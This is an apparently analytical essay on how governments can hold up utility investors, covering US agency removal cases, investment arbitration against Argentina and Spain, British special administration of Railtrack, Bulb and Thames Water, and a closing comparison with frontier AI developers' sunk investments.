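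The Court decided *Trump v. Cook* on the same day, by five votes to four. Trump had tried to remove Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, over allegations of mortgage fraud before she took office. The Court upheld the governors' protection from removal without cause because the Federal Reserve follows the tradition of the country's first two national banks (Congressional Research Service, 2026, *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors*). It held that a governor must receive notice and a chance to respond before being removed, but it did not decide whether the allegations against Cook would be enough to remove her. American law now protects central bankers in a way it probably does not protect energy regulators, although economists have used much the same argument for the independence of both.

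If a president wants lower prices, at-will removal again exposes a utility investor to the larger loss in the earlier example, 254 instead of 55. A president might equally want high returns to encourage construction, but investors in a thirty-year asset also have to consider his successors. Presidents could already influence these agencies in other ways before the ruling. FERC, for example, had begun work on rules for connecting very large electricity users at the Energy Secretary's direction. A 2025 executive order also requires independent agencies to send major rules to the White House for review, and *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (National Law Review, 2026) points out that the president can now enforce this by firing officials who refuse.

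Customers may also lose protection. In *Former FERC officials concerned about Supreme Court Slaughter decision impacts* (Trabish, 2026), former FERC chair Jon Wellinghoff says they would be exposed to the worst aspects of competitive markets without informed regulatory review.

Much of American utility regulation does not depend on federal commissioners' job security. State commissions set local electricity distribution prices, and *Slaughter* concerns the president's power over federal officers. FERC still has to follow its statute and fair procedures, and utilities can still ask a court to enforce the constitutional minimum return. But commissioners' independence mattered most when a new majority might choose a lower return that was still lawful, because a court cannot easily restore what investors lose that way.

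Congress could make sudden changes harder without protecting commissioners from being fired. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum or a supermajority vote. If a five-member commission needed four votes and one party could hold only three seats, the president's party could not cut prices alone. The president could still fire the other members, but the commission could not act without them. Existing prices would then stay in place, but the company also couldn't get an increase it needed to pay for new investment. A president would probably veto such a law, so Congress would need a two-thirds majority in both houses to override the veto.

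## Treaties and arbitration as outside enforcement

A government can dismiss a regulator or amend a law, but it has much less power over a tribunal abroad. States have promised to protect one another's investors in more than 2,000 investment treaties, most of which let an investor bring a claim against a state without going through that state's courts.

### How a claim works

Under the two main protections in most treaties, the state may not expropriate an investment without compensation and must give investors *fair and equitable treatment*, a phrase that few treaties define. International lawyers call it indirect expropriation when a state takes a utility's quasi-rents through prices, as Spiller and Tommasi note, but tribunals usually require that the investor has lost control of the investment or nearly all of its value. In the network example, a cut in revenue from 160 to 120 would still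 leave the owner earning 6% on its 1,000, so an expropriation claim would probably fail. A claim of unfair treatment might succeed, because the tribunal would then ask whether the state had overturned terms on which the investor reasonably relied.

Many claims go to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank Group. Each side picks one arbitrator, and if the two sides cannot agree on a third, ICSID appoints one. Neither side can appeal, but a separate committee can annul an award for a few serious defects. More than 150 countries have agreed to enforce the sums ICSID tribunals award as if their own courts had ordered payment. But these countries generally do not let creditors seize property that a foreign state uses for public purposes, such as an embassy, so a winning investor has to look for commercial assets.

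### CMS and Argentina's gas tariffs

In 1992 Argentina split up its state gas monopoly for sale. One of the new companies, TGN, received a 35-year licence to transport gas. It was to calculate its tariffs in dollars, convert them to pesos on each bill, and adjust them every six months for US inflation. The government also promised not to freeze the tariffs or change the licence's basic rules without TGN's consent. CMS, a Michigan company, bought about 29% of TGN from 1995 onwards. CMS said it paid almost $175 million, according to ICSID's *CMS Argentina Award* (2005).

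During a recession in 2000, the gas companies twice agreed to postpone the inflation adjustment, on condition that they could recover the lost income later. A judge suspended the second agreement, the regulator kept the tariffs frozen, and CMS filed its claim in July 2001. In January 2002, after a run on the banks and a default on the national debt, an emergency law abolished the adjustments and converted the dollar tariffs to pesos at one peso per dollar. The peso soon fell to about a third of a dollar.

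If the network in the example had cost 1,000 dollars, its owner would now collect 160 pesos a year and, until local prices rose, still spend 60 pesos on running costs. The remaining 100 pesos would be worth about 33 dollars, a return of 3.3% instead of 10%. An owner who had borrowed 500 dollars at 10% could not cover the 50 dollars of annual interest from this income.

Argentina replied that the licence had never guaranteed a profit and that the tariffs already included a premium for the country's risks. TGN had also chosen to borrow abroad, although its own 1995 prospectus had warned about a devaluation. Argentina said that raising tariffs by 300%, as CMS wanted, would have paralysed public services.

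The tribunal rejected the expropriation claim in 2005 because CMS still owned and controlled its shares, but it found that Argentina had treated CMS unfairly. It did not accept that the licence was so rigid that Argentina had to act alone. The rules provided for a tariff review every five years and extraordinary reviews in between, and Argentina never completed the review due in 2002. The tribunal awarded $133.2 million, about half of what CMS had claimed. Azurix, the water company from Buenos Aires province, won about $165 million in 2006 on similar grounds.

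### Why tribunals disagreed about the emergency

Argentina also argued that the crisis excused it. Under customary international law, a state can plead *necessity* only if breaking its obligation was the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger, and the state did not contribute substantially to the danger. The treaty between Argentina and the United States had its own clause allowing measures "necessary for the maintenance of public order" or to protect essential security interests.

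The CMS tribunal applied the customary tests to both arguments and rejected both. It was not convinced that Argentina had no alternative, and it thought the government's own policies had helped cause the crisis. Few governments could pass these tests in an economic crisis, because economists can nearly always suggest another policy and trace part of the trouble to earlier policies.

A year later, another tribunal reached a different conclusion under the same treaty in ICSID's *Decision on Liability* (2006), on a claim by LG&E, an American investor in gas distribution. Judge Francisco Rezek sat on both tribunals. The second tribunal accepted that necessity excused Argentina from December 1, 2001 to April 26, 2003, as ICSID's later award to LG&E records. Investors therefore bore the losses from those months, and Argentina had to pay for its breaches before and after that period.

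The committees that reviewed these cases also disagreed. The tribunals in two more gas cases, Sempra and Enron, had rejected necessity for much the same reasons as the CMS tribunal. According to Mondaq's *The recent annulments of two ICSID arbitral awards in Sempra*, one committee annulled the Sempra award because the tribunal had not applied the treaty's own clause, and another annulled the Enron award because the tribunal had not properly applied the customary tests. The CMS committee found two manifest errors of law but concluded that it had no power to correct them and left the damages in place, according to IISD's *CMS v. Argentina* (2011).

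Gilbert and Newbery's model supports a case for an emergency exception, because it suggests that a promise may last longer if investors receive less in bad times and more in good ones. But investors need to know about the exception in advance to ask for a return that reflects it, and nobody could have predicted this one from the treaty. The treaty's protection was also least certain in a crisis, when a government has most to gain from breaking its word.

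Argentina did not pay CMS after the committee's 2007 decision, and CMS sold the award to a financial investor. In 2012 the United States withdrew trade preferences from Argentina over unpaid awards. In October 2013, twelve years after CMS filed its claim, Argentina settled this award and four others, including Azurix's, at a discount and in government bonds.

### Spain's payments for renewable energy

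Argentina had given TGN a licence, but Spain made its promise to renewable-energy investors in a general decree. Royal Decree 661/2007 set fixed prices for electricity from new solar and wind plants. Solar plants would receive the fixed price for 25 years and a lower price after that. Under the decree, later tariff reviews would not affect existing plants. Investors built far more solar capacity than the government had planned for. Electricity bills did not cover the system's costs, and by 2013 the accumulated shortfall exceeded €25 billion.

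Spain limited the payments to solar plants in 2010 and, as Charles Russell Speechlys recounts, repealed the decree in 2013 and 2014. The new rules gave each plant a return of about 7.4% before tax over its whole life, based on the costs of a standard efficient plant, and counted what the plant had already earned toward that return.

Suppose a solar plant cost 1,000 and the decree gave it 128 a year above its running costs for 25 years, a return of about 12%. At a 7.4% return from the start, it would have received about 84 a year for 30 years. If the government introduces the lower return after five years and counts the 128 a year already paid toward it, the plant receives only about 61 a year from then on.

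Foreign investors sued Spain under the Energy Charter Treaty, a 1994 agreement that protects energy investments. Chambers' *Investor–State Arbitration 2025* (2025) counts more than 50 claims against Spain, worth over €10 billion in total. Spain has consistently defended the cuts as necessary and proportionate. Spanish owners could only go to Spanish courts, and Silván and Manzanedo (2025) report in the same guide that investors who did so lost completely in virtually all cases.

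### Was the decree a promise?

*Charanne v. Spain* (2016) concerned only the 2010 cuts. The tribunal held that a general decree was not a specific commitment to particular investors, and that a careful investor should have known that Spain could change its regulations. Guido Tawil, who had represented CMS against Argentina, dissented. He argued that a law designed to attract a limited group of investors can create expectations that the treaty protects.

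Later tribunals mostly ruled against Spain, but for different reasons. In *Eiser* (2017) the tribunal held that Spain could change its rules, but not so radically that existing investments lost nearly all their value. A committee annulled that award in 2020 because an arbitrator had not disclosed his ties to an expert witness. In *Masdar* (2018) the tribunal relied partly on letters in which Spain had confirmed that particular plants qualified for the 2007 payments. The tribunal in *RREEF* held that investors were entitled to a reasonable return but not to the original tariff, and that Spain could not reduce future payments to recover past ones.

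These interpretations are worth very different amounts to an investor. If the decree guaranteed nothing, the owner of the plant in the example has no claim. If it guaranteed the tariff, the owner has lost 67 a year. If Spain could lower the return but not count past earnings, the loss is about 23 a year. An investor in 2007 could not have known which interpretation would apply. A licence that specified the plant and the price would have removed most of this doubt.

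### Collecting from Spain

By May 2026 Spain had lost 27 of 52 cases, although some awards were still under challenge, according to Daily Jus' *2025 Arbitration Year in Review Spain* (2026). Estimates of the unpaid total range from about $1.5 billion to more than €2.3 billion. The higher figure includes interest and legal costs, according to Euro Weekly News' *Multi-billion euro renewable arbitration claims linked to air navigation revenues in Spain* (2026).

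Spain's main support comes from the European Union. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that investors from one member state cannot use the treaty to take another member state to arbitration. The European Commission also regards the awards as state aid, meaning subsidies that need its approval, and in 2025 it ordered Spain not to pay an award to the investor Antin. Jenner & Block's *European Commission Decision at Odds with International Arbitration Practice* points out that some of the claims came from Japanese investors. The court's ruling does not cover those claims, though the state-aid argument might.

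Enforcement of the RREEF award has depended heavily on where the creditor sued. The tribunal ordered Spain to pay €59.6 million in 2019, and an American fund, Blasket, later bought the claim. Chambers reports that an Australian court enforced it along with three other awards, for more than €469 million in total. In June 2025 Blasket got a Belgian court to freeze €75.76 million in air-traffic charges that a Brussels organization was due to pass on to Spain's state air navigation company. Another Belgian ruling lifted the freeze in October 2026, and UA.News' *Belgian court lifts freeze on €75.76m in Spanish assets* reports that Blasket has to pay legal costs. Europa Press' *Justicia belga anula embargo de Blasket contra España* (2026) reports that the court considered enforcement illegal under EU law.

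Creditors have done better outside the EU. On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear Spain's appeal, as the American government had recommended (Infobae, *EEUU rechaza el recurso de España y despeja el camino*, 2026). By October, American courts had issued 13 judgments against Spain (El Español, *La Justicia de Estados Unidos suma cuatro nuevas condenas contra España*, 2026). Singapore rejected a Spanish appeal over €291 million the same month. But a judgment does not guarantee payment, and creditors have started proceedings to seize a building in Utrecht that houses a Spanish cultural institute. In November, Spain was still appealing in Washington (Hanson, *Renewables Investors Defend $400M Of Awards Against Spain*, 2026).

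Spain's position inside the EU may also weaken. In November 2026 an Advocate General, who advises the Court of Justice, rejected the government's main argument for not paying the awards, according to *La UE tumba la excusa de Sánchez para seguir impagando los laudos* (Sánchez de la Cruz, 2026), an article hostile to the government. The judges often follow such opinions but do not have to.

### Guarantees from a development bank

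A *political-risk guarantee* saves the investor from collecting from the state. The World Bank, for example, can promise a utility's lenders that it will pay them if the government breaks specified commitments and the utility defaults as a result. The government agrees beforehand to repay whatever the World Bank pays out.

Suppose lenders provide 600 of the network's cost at 10% interest, and the World Bank guarantees the loan. If the government promised to allow revenue of 160 but cuts it to 80, the utility defaults, the World Bank pays the lenders 600, and the government owes the World Bank 600. Repaying that costs about 60 a year at 10%, so the government and its customers together gain only 20 a year from the cut instead of 80. In the formula for repeated dealings, this lowers the threshold from 0.80 to 0.50. The shareholders still lose the 400 they invested.

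A poor country can ignore one foreign company more easily than it can ignore the World Bank, from which it expects to keep borrowing. In 2000 the World Bank Group's insurer, the Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency, paid Enron $15 million after Indonesia suspended a power project. This was the agency's first claim payment since its founding in 1988, and Indonesia agreed to reimburse it. Such a guarantee puts less pressure on a rich country like Spain, which does not need the bank's loans. It also covers only the promises listed in the contract, up to a fixed amount and for a fee.

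### How much protection a treaty gives

The right to arbitrate may be worth much less than an investor's eventual award. Suppose an investor has an even chance of winning, the tribunal awards half the loss, and the state pays twelve years later with 3% interest. At a discount rate of 10%, the claim is worth about 11% of the loss, before lawyers' fees. A government that expects this will find breaking its promise only slightly less attractive. Arbitration on these terms lowers the threshold in the formula from 0.80 to 0.78, whereas a domestic court that reliably secured 50 of the investor's 80 a year lowered it to 0.60. *Spain tops the ranking as the most non compliant state* (Kluwer Arbitration Blog, 2025) reports that states win more cases than investors do, so an even chance may be generous.

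Treaty protection also depends on the country through which an investor holds its investment. NextEra, an American company, could sue Spain because it owned its Spanish plants through Dutch subsidiaries, while a Spanish family with solar panels in a field had no such claim. States can also withdraw from a treaty, as Spain did from the Energy Charter Treaty in 2025, though this did not cancel existing awards or pending cases. The treaty is supposed to protect existing investments for twenty years after a country leaves, but EU members have declared that this does not apply among themselves.

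There is little evidence that treaties deter governments from breaking their promises to investors. A 2021 meta-analysis by Josef Brada, Zdenek Drabek and Ichiro Iwasaki found that investment agreements had almost no effect on foreign investment, which suggests that investors place little value on the protection. Argentina passed its emergency law after CMS had filed its claim, and Spain made its deepest cuts after solar investors had sued. These cases do not show that treaties never work, because when a government keeps its promise for fear of arbitration, there is no claim to study.

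Investors also kept building solar plants in Spain while the country left the arbitration awards against it unpaid. Solar capacity grew from less than 5 gigawatts in 2018 to more than 25 in 2023. Panels had become so cheap that many new plants could sell their electricity at market prices, so their owners had less need for promises from the state.

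## Conditional takeover powers over British utilities

Argentina and Spain worsened the terms of private investments but left the owners in place, whereas British ministers can also seek to remove the owners. When a water, rail or energy company becomes insolvent or fails badly in its duties, ministers can ask a court to put it into *special administration*. If the court agrees that the conditions hold, it appoints managers to run the company until someone else takes over. This is a *conditional takeover regime*, a legal power for the state to take control of a firm under conditions stated in advance.

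Investors can accept a conditional takeover power if they trust the state to wait until its conditions are met. *Early use* means using the power before then, as Railtrack's shareholders alleged the state did in 2001. Critics of Thames Water have complained since 2023 that ministers are waiting too long to use it.

### From petition to new owner

When an ordinary British company gets into trouble, a lender with security over most of the business can usually appoint an administrator without a court hearing, but a water company's lenders cannot. PwC's *Water Industry Special Administration Process* explains that the law lets only ministers and the regulator, Ofwat, apply for administration, because they have the public interest in mind. Ofwat needs a minister's consent to apply.

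A special administration order over a water company can be sought on two main grounds. The insolvency ground applies if the company cannot pay its debts or is likely to become unable to. The performance ground applies if it has broken a principal duty, or is likely to, so seriously that it should not keep its licence. A breach does not count if the regulator has already served notice that it will not enforce the duty, for example because the company has undertaken to fix the problem. Section 24 of the Water Industry Act, *Special administration orders made on special petitions* (1991), requires the High Court to be "satisfied" that a ground exists, so the minister's opinion is not enough. Even then, the judge can refuse, because the section provides only that the court "may" make the order.

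Once the court makes a special administration order, the administrators take control from the directors, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Changes to the special administration regime for UK water companies*. The company keeps its staff and customers and goes on supplying water, often with government loans. Its creditors cannot seize the pumps and pipes while the order is in force.

The administrators then look for a buyer. Since 2024 they can instead rescue the company by restructuring its debts, but Latham & Watkins' *Pouring Oil on Troubled Waters* notes that this option exists only if the company entered administration on the insolvency ground. The performance ground is therefore less useful when debt is a large part of a company's trouble.

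Whatever a buyer pays goes first to the costs of the administration, then to lenders and finally to shareholders. Suppose a company owes 600 and the administration costs 50. If the company sells for 900, lenders get their 600 back and shareholders get 250. If it sells for 500, lenders get 450 and shareholders get nothing. Shareholders have no claim to compensation for losing control.

Protection for lenders to water companies weakened in 2024. If an ordinary administrator sells an asset that secures a loan, the lender can expect up to the asset's market value. When a water company is in special administration, the lender now gets only a price consistent with the purpose of that administration, which could be lower (Clifford Chance's *Water industry companies special administration regime* (2024)). By the time of the change, Thames Water's difficulties were already public and its lenders had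 advanced most of the money.

### When the state can cause the insolvency

A court can check fairly easily whether a company can pay its debts. But the state influences a utility's income, so the state may be able to cause the insolvency that lets it take over the company.

Suppose the network in the earlier example cost 1,000, of which lenders supplied 600 and shareholders 400, all at 10%. Revenue of 160 covers 60 in running costs, 60 in interest and 40 for shareholders. If the regulator cuts revenue to 110, only 50 is left after running costs, too little to pay the 60 in interest, and the company is insolvent. A buyer who also wanted a 10% return would then pay no more than 500 for the network. A state-backed buyer could take it for 500 and then persuade the regulator to restore revenue to 160, making it worth 1,000 again. Buying out the shareholders and lenders openly would have cost 1,000,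 so the state saves 500 by making the company insolvent first.

Railway Gazette similarly wrote in 2001 that administration was far worse for shareholders than nationalisation, because governments usually pay fair compensation when they nationalise a company. This gives ministers a reason to prefer administration even when their real aim is to acquire the company outright. An independent regulator should prevent the squeeze in the example, provided ministers cannot dictate her decisions.

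### The end of Railtrack

Railtrack owned Britain's track, signals and stations. The government floated it on the stock market in 1996, and public subsidy supplied about two-thirds of its revenue. In October 2000 a train derailed on a broken rail at Hatfield, killing four people. Railtrack imposed speed limits across the network and replaced large amounts of track, which raised its costs and made it liable to pay penalties to the train companies. The cost of modernising the west coast line was also rising from £2.1 billion to about £8 billion, according to the National Audit Office's *Network Rail* (2004).

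In April 2001 the government agreed to bring forward £1.5 billion of funding. Railtrack in turn agreed to a public statement that the government stood behind the rail system but not individual companies and their shareholders. Investors therefore had some warning, although the statement didn't mention administration.

The transport secretary, Stephen Byers, gave Parliament his account of what followed (Hansard, 2001). He said Railtrack's chairman, John Robinson, told him on July 25 that without more public money the company could not declare itself a going concern when it published its results on November 8. Robinson later disputed this account of the meeting. In August the company's advisers set out three options: restructuring, renationalisation or receivership. Railtrack then asked the government to cover its costs plus a profit, and to suspend the regulatory system for four years. Byers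 called this a blank cheque and refused it on Friday, October 5.

Byers had prepared for the refusal. He told Parliament that November that officials had approached the accountants Ernst & Young on August 23 about running the company, and that the government had draft rules for railway administration printed on September 28 (Hansard (2001)). These dates are weak evidence of whether the government was planning a takeover, because a responsible government that expected a collapse would have made the same preparations.

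On Sunday, October 7, Byers petitioned the High Court, forecasting that Railtrack would be £700 million short by December 8 and £1.7 billion short by the end of March. Mr Justice Lightman found that the company was, or was likely to become, unable to pay its debts. He called an order "absolutely essential" and made it the same day. The order covered the operating company, Railtrack plc, but not its parent, Railtrack Group, whose shares the public held.

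### The regulator's power to raise Railtrack's income

The petition's forecast was based on a fixed income for Railtrack, but the rail regulator, Tom Winsor, could raise that income without a minister's approval. He set the charges that train companies paid to use the track, and he could hold an interim review if Railtrack's costs had changed. The government subsidised most of the train companies, so taxpayers would have paid for most of any increase in charges, even if Byers refused Railtrack a subsidy.

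Winsor told MPs in November 2001 that Byers had warned him that the government would introduce emergency legislation to take away his powers if he offered Railtrack further financial help (The Independent). Byers admitted that officials had drafted emergency legislation as a contingency, but "categorically denied" threatening to use it (Public Finance, *Byers stands by his actions*, 2001). He also declined to tell Parliament when he had ordered the drafting of a law to direct the regulator (Hansard, 2001).

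The threat may not have changed the outcome. Winsor later told BBC News that Railtrack had seen no point in a review unless he could finish it in 24 hours. No regulator could have worked out the cost of repairing a national railway in that time, especially for a company that kept no register of the condition of its assets. Winsor might have been able to announce a review and reassure the banks until he finished it, but Railtrack's directors did not press for one.

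Winsor's review of December 2003, two years later, gives some idea of how much the power was worth. It allowed Network Rail, Railtrack's successor, £22.2 billion of spending over five years. The rate base rose from £7.3 billion to £17.7 billion. About £7.5 billion of the increase was past overspending and revenue shortfalls, which passengers and taxpayers would repay over time.

Railtrack's shareholders could not have counted on terms that good. Winsor did not want to hold Network Rail responsible for Railtrack's inefficiency, but he would have had good reason to hold Railtrack responsible. He also felt he had little choice about some of the overspending, because the government had decided to pay Railtrack's creditors in full and Network Rail had to be able to borrow. But the review shows that Railtrack's insolvency depended partly on a decision that had not yet been made when Byers went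 to court.

### What the shareholders were paid

At first Byers offered shareholders no new money. They would get whatever value was left in Railtrack Group. He rejected the directors' request for £3.60 a share, which he said could cost taxpayers £1.5 billion, but he promised lenders that they could transfer their loans to a new company without losing principal or interest.

By March 2002 he had changed his position. Network Rail, a company without shareholders that the government had set up to make a bid, offered £500 million for the shares in Railtrack plc. The government contributed £300 million, which ministers said was to pay for an early exit from administration. In the House of Lords, the opposition called it "the U-turn of all U-turns" (Hansard (2002)). Railtrack Group's shareholders accepted the offer in July, and Network Rail took over in October. Including the group's other assets,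 shareholders could expect about £2.50 a share, compared with £2.80 when trading stopped.

The shareholders got this improvement because they were in a strong bargaining position. Network Rail was buying shares that belonged to Railtrack Group, so it needed the Group's consent, and every month of delay was expensive. The administrators were cautious about new investment and had made little progress on costs. The government had lent them £1.932 billion by March 2002, and they repaid it that month (Hansard (2002)). It also guaranteed up to £4.5 billion of loans and other liabilities (Hansard (2003)). Railtrack Group could also have sued. Theresa May, of the opposition, asked in a parliamentary question that July on what basis the Group would waive its claims against the government (Hansard (2002)).

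No competing bid tested whether £500 million was a fair price. The National Audit Office reports that a potential bidder called Swiftrail dropped out partly because the government had said it preferred a company without shareholders and had already given financial backing to one. Railtrack's poor records also discouraged Swiftrail. Swiftrail did not complain of unfair treatment, but investors who might lose a company this way would want a more open sale.

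### Weir v Secretary of State for Transport

About 50,000 private shareholders thought £500 million was too little and sued for £157 million. They argued that Byers had engineered the insolvency so he could take the network without compensating them. Their main claim was misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that an official meant to harm the claimant or knew he was acting unlawfully. They also claimed that the government had violated their right to their possessions under the European Convention on Human Rights.

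Winsor's written evidence supported them. He repeated his account of the threat and alleged that Byers had been ready to pay shareholders £1 billion "to go quietly", but had not needed to because Railtrack's management "threw in the towel". The government's lawyers chose not to challenge this testimony, according to *Byers ‘was ready with £1bn rail offer’*, a newspaper report of the trial. Lawyers sometimes leave evidence unchallenged because it would not decide the case even if true.

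Mr Justice Lindsay dismissed the claim in October 2005. He held that a funder does not create an insolvency by paying only what the recipient is entitled to, and that he had no sufficient reason to find that Byers had meant to harm the shareholders' finances (*Weir and others v Secretary of State for Transport and Another*). The Financial Times called the defeat "brutal" and agreed with the judge that Railtrack's directors were partly responsible (MoneyWeek's *Railtrack Shareholders’ Brutal Defeat*).

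Lightman found that the legal condition for the takeover was met, and Lindsay found that Byers had not manufactured it. The finding about funds is persuasive because Railtrack had no right to an unlimited subsidy, but it is a weaker answer to the complaint about the regulator. Railtrack had a right to ask an independent regulator for more income, and that right is worth less if a minister threatens to abolish the regulator's powers. But the shareholders had to prove what Byers intended, and he could also have threatened Winsor to protect the taxpayer.

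Suing was expensive too. Before the trial, the lead claimant asked the court to limit his liability for the government's legal costs to £1.35 million. The government would agree only to £2.5 million, paid in advance (Litigation Letter's *Costs protection*). A group of 50,000 people can raise that much, but the cost would put off a smaller group with an equally good case.

### Did rail finance become more expensive?

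Anthony Bolton, a fund manager at Fidelity, said in 2001 that it was the worst case of a government mistreating shareholders he could remember in 30 years. The opposition predicted in Parliament that the new company would have to pay a premium to borrow.

Network Rail borrowed cheaply. Its banks, many of which had lent to Railtrack, charged it 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points more than the rate at which banks lent to one another. The National Audit Office estimated that its short-term borrowing cost only £20 million to £35 million a year more than public-sector borrowing would have. Winsor also lowered the allowed return from 8% to between 6.5% and 7%.

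These figures reveal little about investors' trust, because the state carried the risk. A public body, the Strategic Rail Authority, supported £21 billion of Network Rail's borrowing, and Winsor lowered the return because the new structure was less risky. Lenders had also just seen the government repay Railtrack's creditors in full. Shareholders, unlike lenders, had reason to demand a higher return, but Network Rail had no shareholders. The network never returned to ordinary private ownership. Official statisticians reclassified Network Rail as part of the public sector in 2014, and it has borrowed from the government since.

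If the takeover raised the cost of capital, the effect would have appeared in other industries where the state relied on private shareholders. Commentators at the time agreed that the takeover had damaged the government's credibility in future deals, but this was a prediction. Any effect on the cost of capital would be difficult to measure because interest rates and share prices were moving for many other reasons after September 2001.

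### Bulb

Bulb, an energy supplier with about 1.5 million customers, entered special administration without dispute in November 2021. Wholesale gas prices had risen far above what the regulator's price cap let it charge, and Bulb announced that it could not continue. The regulator would normally have moved its customers to another supplier, but no rival could easily take on so many at once. The court appointed administrators, the government funded the purchase of energy, and Octopus Energy bought the business in December 2022.

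The price cap had helped to cause Bulb's insolvency, as low access charges had helped to cause Railtrack's. But the cap applied to every supplier, and more than two dozen others had already failed or soon would, so nobody could plausibly claim that the government had singled out Bulb. Bulb also owned no pipes or wires, so the state had little to gain by taking it over, and it spent a good deal of public money to keep Bulb's customers supplied.

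### Thames Water and the risk of late use

Thames Water supplies around 16 million people and has about £20 billion of debt. Ministers have been preparing for special administration since at least August 2025, when they lined up the insolvency firm FTI Consulting as a possible administrator (The Independent's *Government lines up insolvency firm in case of Thames Water collapse*). No water company has entered special administration before.

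Some evidence supports each ground. Thames Water's pollution incidents averaged 55 a month in the first nine months of 2026, up from 38 the year before, although these figures include minor incidents and the company attributes the rise to a change in how it has to count them (LBC's *Thames Water accused of 'horrendous' pollution spike ahead of crunch credit decision* (2026)). In July 2026 the company said it would run out of money by November. Supporters of administration argue it would cut the debt and free money for repairs. Robert Forrester, a former Environment Agency official, also thinks the company has taken advantage of the lack of any deterrent.

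Andy Burnham, who became prime minister that summer, said nationalisation was the best solution for Thames, but by August he had reportedly put the idea on hold. According to Eastern Eye's *Andy Burnham wanted to seize Thames Water*, officials feared a £2 billion bill and losing in court. The water minister, Emma Hardy, spoke of "a high bar" and said the government would need compelling evidence. There might also be no buyer. Creditors were considering legal action to recover their debt if the state took control (Reuters' *Thames Water creditors propose 'golden share' to avoid nationalization* (2026)).

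The creditors can also prevent the insolvency ground from applying by lending more. In the autumn they agreed to provide another £2.4 billion, enough to last until autumn 2027. At a High Court hearing in late November, the company asked to postpone repayment of some of its debt from March 2027 to March 2028. Parke reports in *Thames Water warns High Court it will ‘most likely’ plunge into administration* that the company's lawyer said special administration was the most likely consequence if the court refused. Creditors were due to vote on December 17, and the company expected to return to court on January 13. Ofwat did not object to the delay but declined to endorse the creditors' wider plan.

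Thames Water's creditors submitted the final version of their rescue plan in early December, after the previous government had rejected an earlier version in June. The plan includes £3.5 billion of new equity, more than £6.5 billion of new loans and a write-off of 40% (£6.4 billion) of what the company owes them. The government would get a "golden share" with a veto over foreign takeovers and large asset sales (LBC's *Thames Water creditors submit final £10bn rescue plan to get Government backing*). Ofwat was still reviewing the plan.

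The write-off implies that the creditors are owed about £16 billion. If they expected to lose 60% of that in special administration, avoiding it would be worth £3.2 billion to them, which is more than the autumn loan. Their willingness to lend is therefore weak evidence that the company is healthy. Customers may also be worse off because of the delay, since the creditors want the regulator to waive some performance penalties for a period in return for a £1.47 billion improvement fund.

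### Early and late use as opposite errors

A government that makes early use harder will usually make late use more likely. Suppose that taking over a company that has not met the conditions does damage worth E, mostly by frightening other investors, and that leaving a failing company alone does damage worth L. If the chance that the conditions hold is p, a takeover is worthwhile when

pL > (1 − p)E, or p > E/(E + L)

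If E is 300 and L is 100, the government should wait until it is 75% sure. If it reduced E to 100, for instance by promising full compensation to owners who turn out to have lost their company wrongly, it could act once it is 50% sure.

British law demands strong evidence but offers no such compensation, which fits what happened in both cases. The court's test restrained the government at Thames, where Burnham wanted control and had a lot of public anger behind him, but held back because he might not be able to prove his case. The test protected Railtrack less, because the petition went from announcement to order in one weekend and the court considered whether the company could pay its debts, not whether the regulator could have helped it do so. If the judge had adjourned for a week to ask Winsor what he intended, the shareholders would have had much less to allege, though the government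 would have had to keep Railtrack supplied with cash in the meantime.

Winsor kept his independence, but that did not save Railtrack. In a letter he left for his successors, he described how he used his "leverage" to stop the next transport secretary, Alistair Darling, from abolishing independent rail regulation (Dark (2007), in *Winsor held gun to Darling’s head and defied bid to oust him*). He also kept the power to raise charges after the takeover, and used it. But the government had a majority of more than 160 in the House of Commons in 2001, so it could have carried out the alleged threat within days. A regulator's legal power to rescue a company protects investors much less if ministers can remove it when the company needs it.

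The water industry has the same weakness. In September 2026, after finding the existing conditions hard to satisfy, Burnham announced new laws to make it easier to take failing water companies into public ownership. Parliament is entitled to pass them, and there is a reasonable case that the present law protects Thames Water's creditors at the expense of its customers. The main questions for investors in the other water companies, however, are how the new laws define failure and how much the state will pay. They invested under the old conditions, and if they dislike the new ones, they cannot remove the pipes.

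## How far AI developers face the utility problem

Investors in AI are less tied down than investors in British water pipes. Frontier AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose models, can move some of what they need for training abroad. Utilities are exposed to hold-up because they combine sunk investment, little competition and customers who are also voters. AI developers also have large sunk investments, but they compete with one another, and voters who worry about AI seem to worry about things other than its price.

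### What an AI developer can take with it

Microsoft planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its 2025 financial year. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced plans to invest $500 billion in American sites over four years. Futurism cites a St. Louis Fed analysis in which AI-related spending accounted for about 38% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, although some economists dispute the figure.

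How much of this money is sunk depends on what it bought.

| Asset | If the developer wants to leave | If the state takes it |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre buildings and grid connections | They stay, but another computing company could rent them | They remain useful for decades |
| Chips | The owner can sell them, for less each year as better chips appear | They remain useful for some years |
| A finished training run | The money is gone | Only the resulting model has any value |
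| Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training | The developer can copy them to another country if export law allows | A copy works as well as the original, but newer models soon surpass it |
| Staff | They can resign | The state has to persuade them to stay |

Suppose a developer spends 1,000 training a model and then 300 a year running it. The weights have no use except running the model, so the developer will keep serving customers as long as it earns more than 300 a year. A government could therefore take nearly all the revenue above that amount, as it could with a power network. But a model may be out of date in two years, whereas a network lasts thirty, so the government could not do this for long.

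The government's promise is easier to keep when the asset is short-lived. In the earlier example, a government with δ = 0.95 would break its promise on a thirty-year network built all at once. It would keep the same promise on an asset that lasts two years, because 0.95² is 0.90, well above the threshold of 0.47. A state that took over an AI developer would soon need new chips, another expensive training run and the same researchers. Data centres are more like utilities, and their owners, often cloud companies, have more reason than AI developers to fear changes in electricity prices, permits and taxes.

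### Competitors and voters

Training a model costs the same however many people use it, so the industry will probably never have many frontier firms. But it does have several, and their positions may not last. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* notes that politicians once wanted to treat Facebook as a public utility, and that the share of American teenagers using it then fell from 71% in 2014–15 to 32% in 2022.

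Competition gives a developer only limited protection. When several companies compete, the government has less reason to squeeze any one of them, but it also loses little by driving one away, provided the others keep investing.

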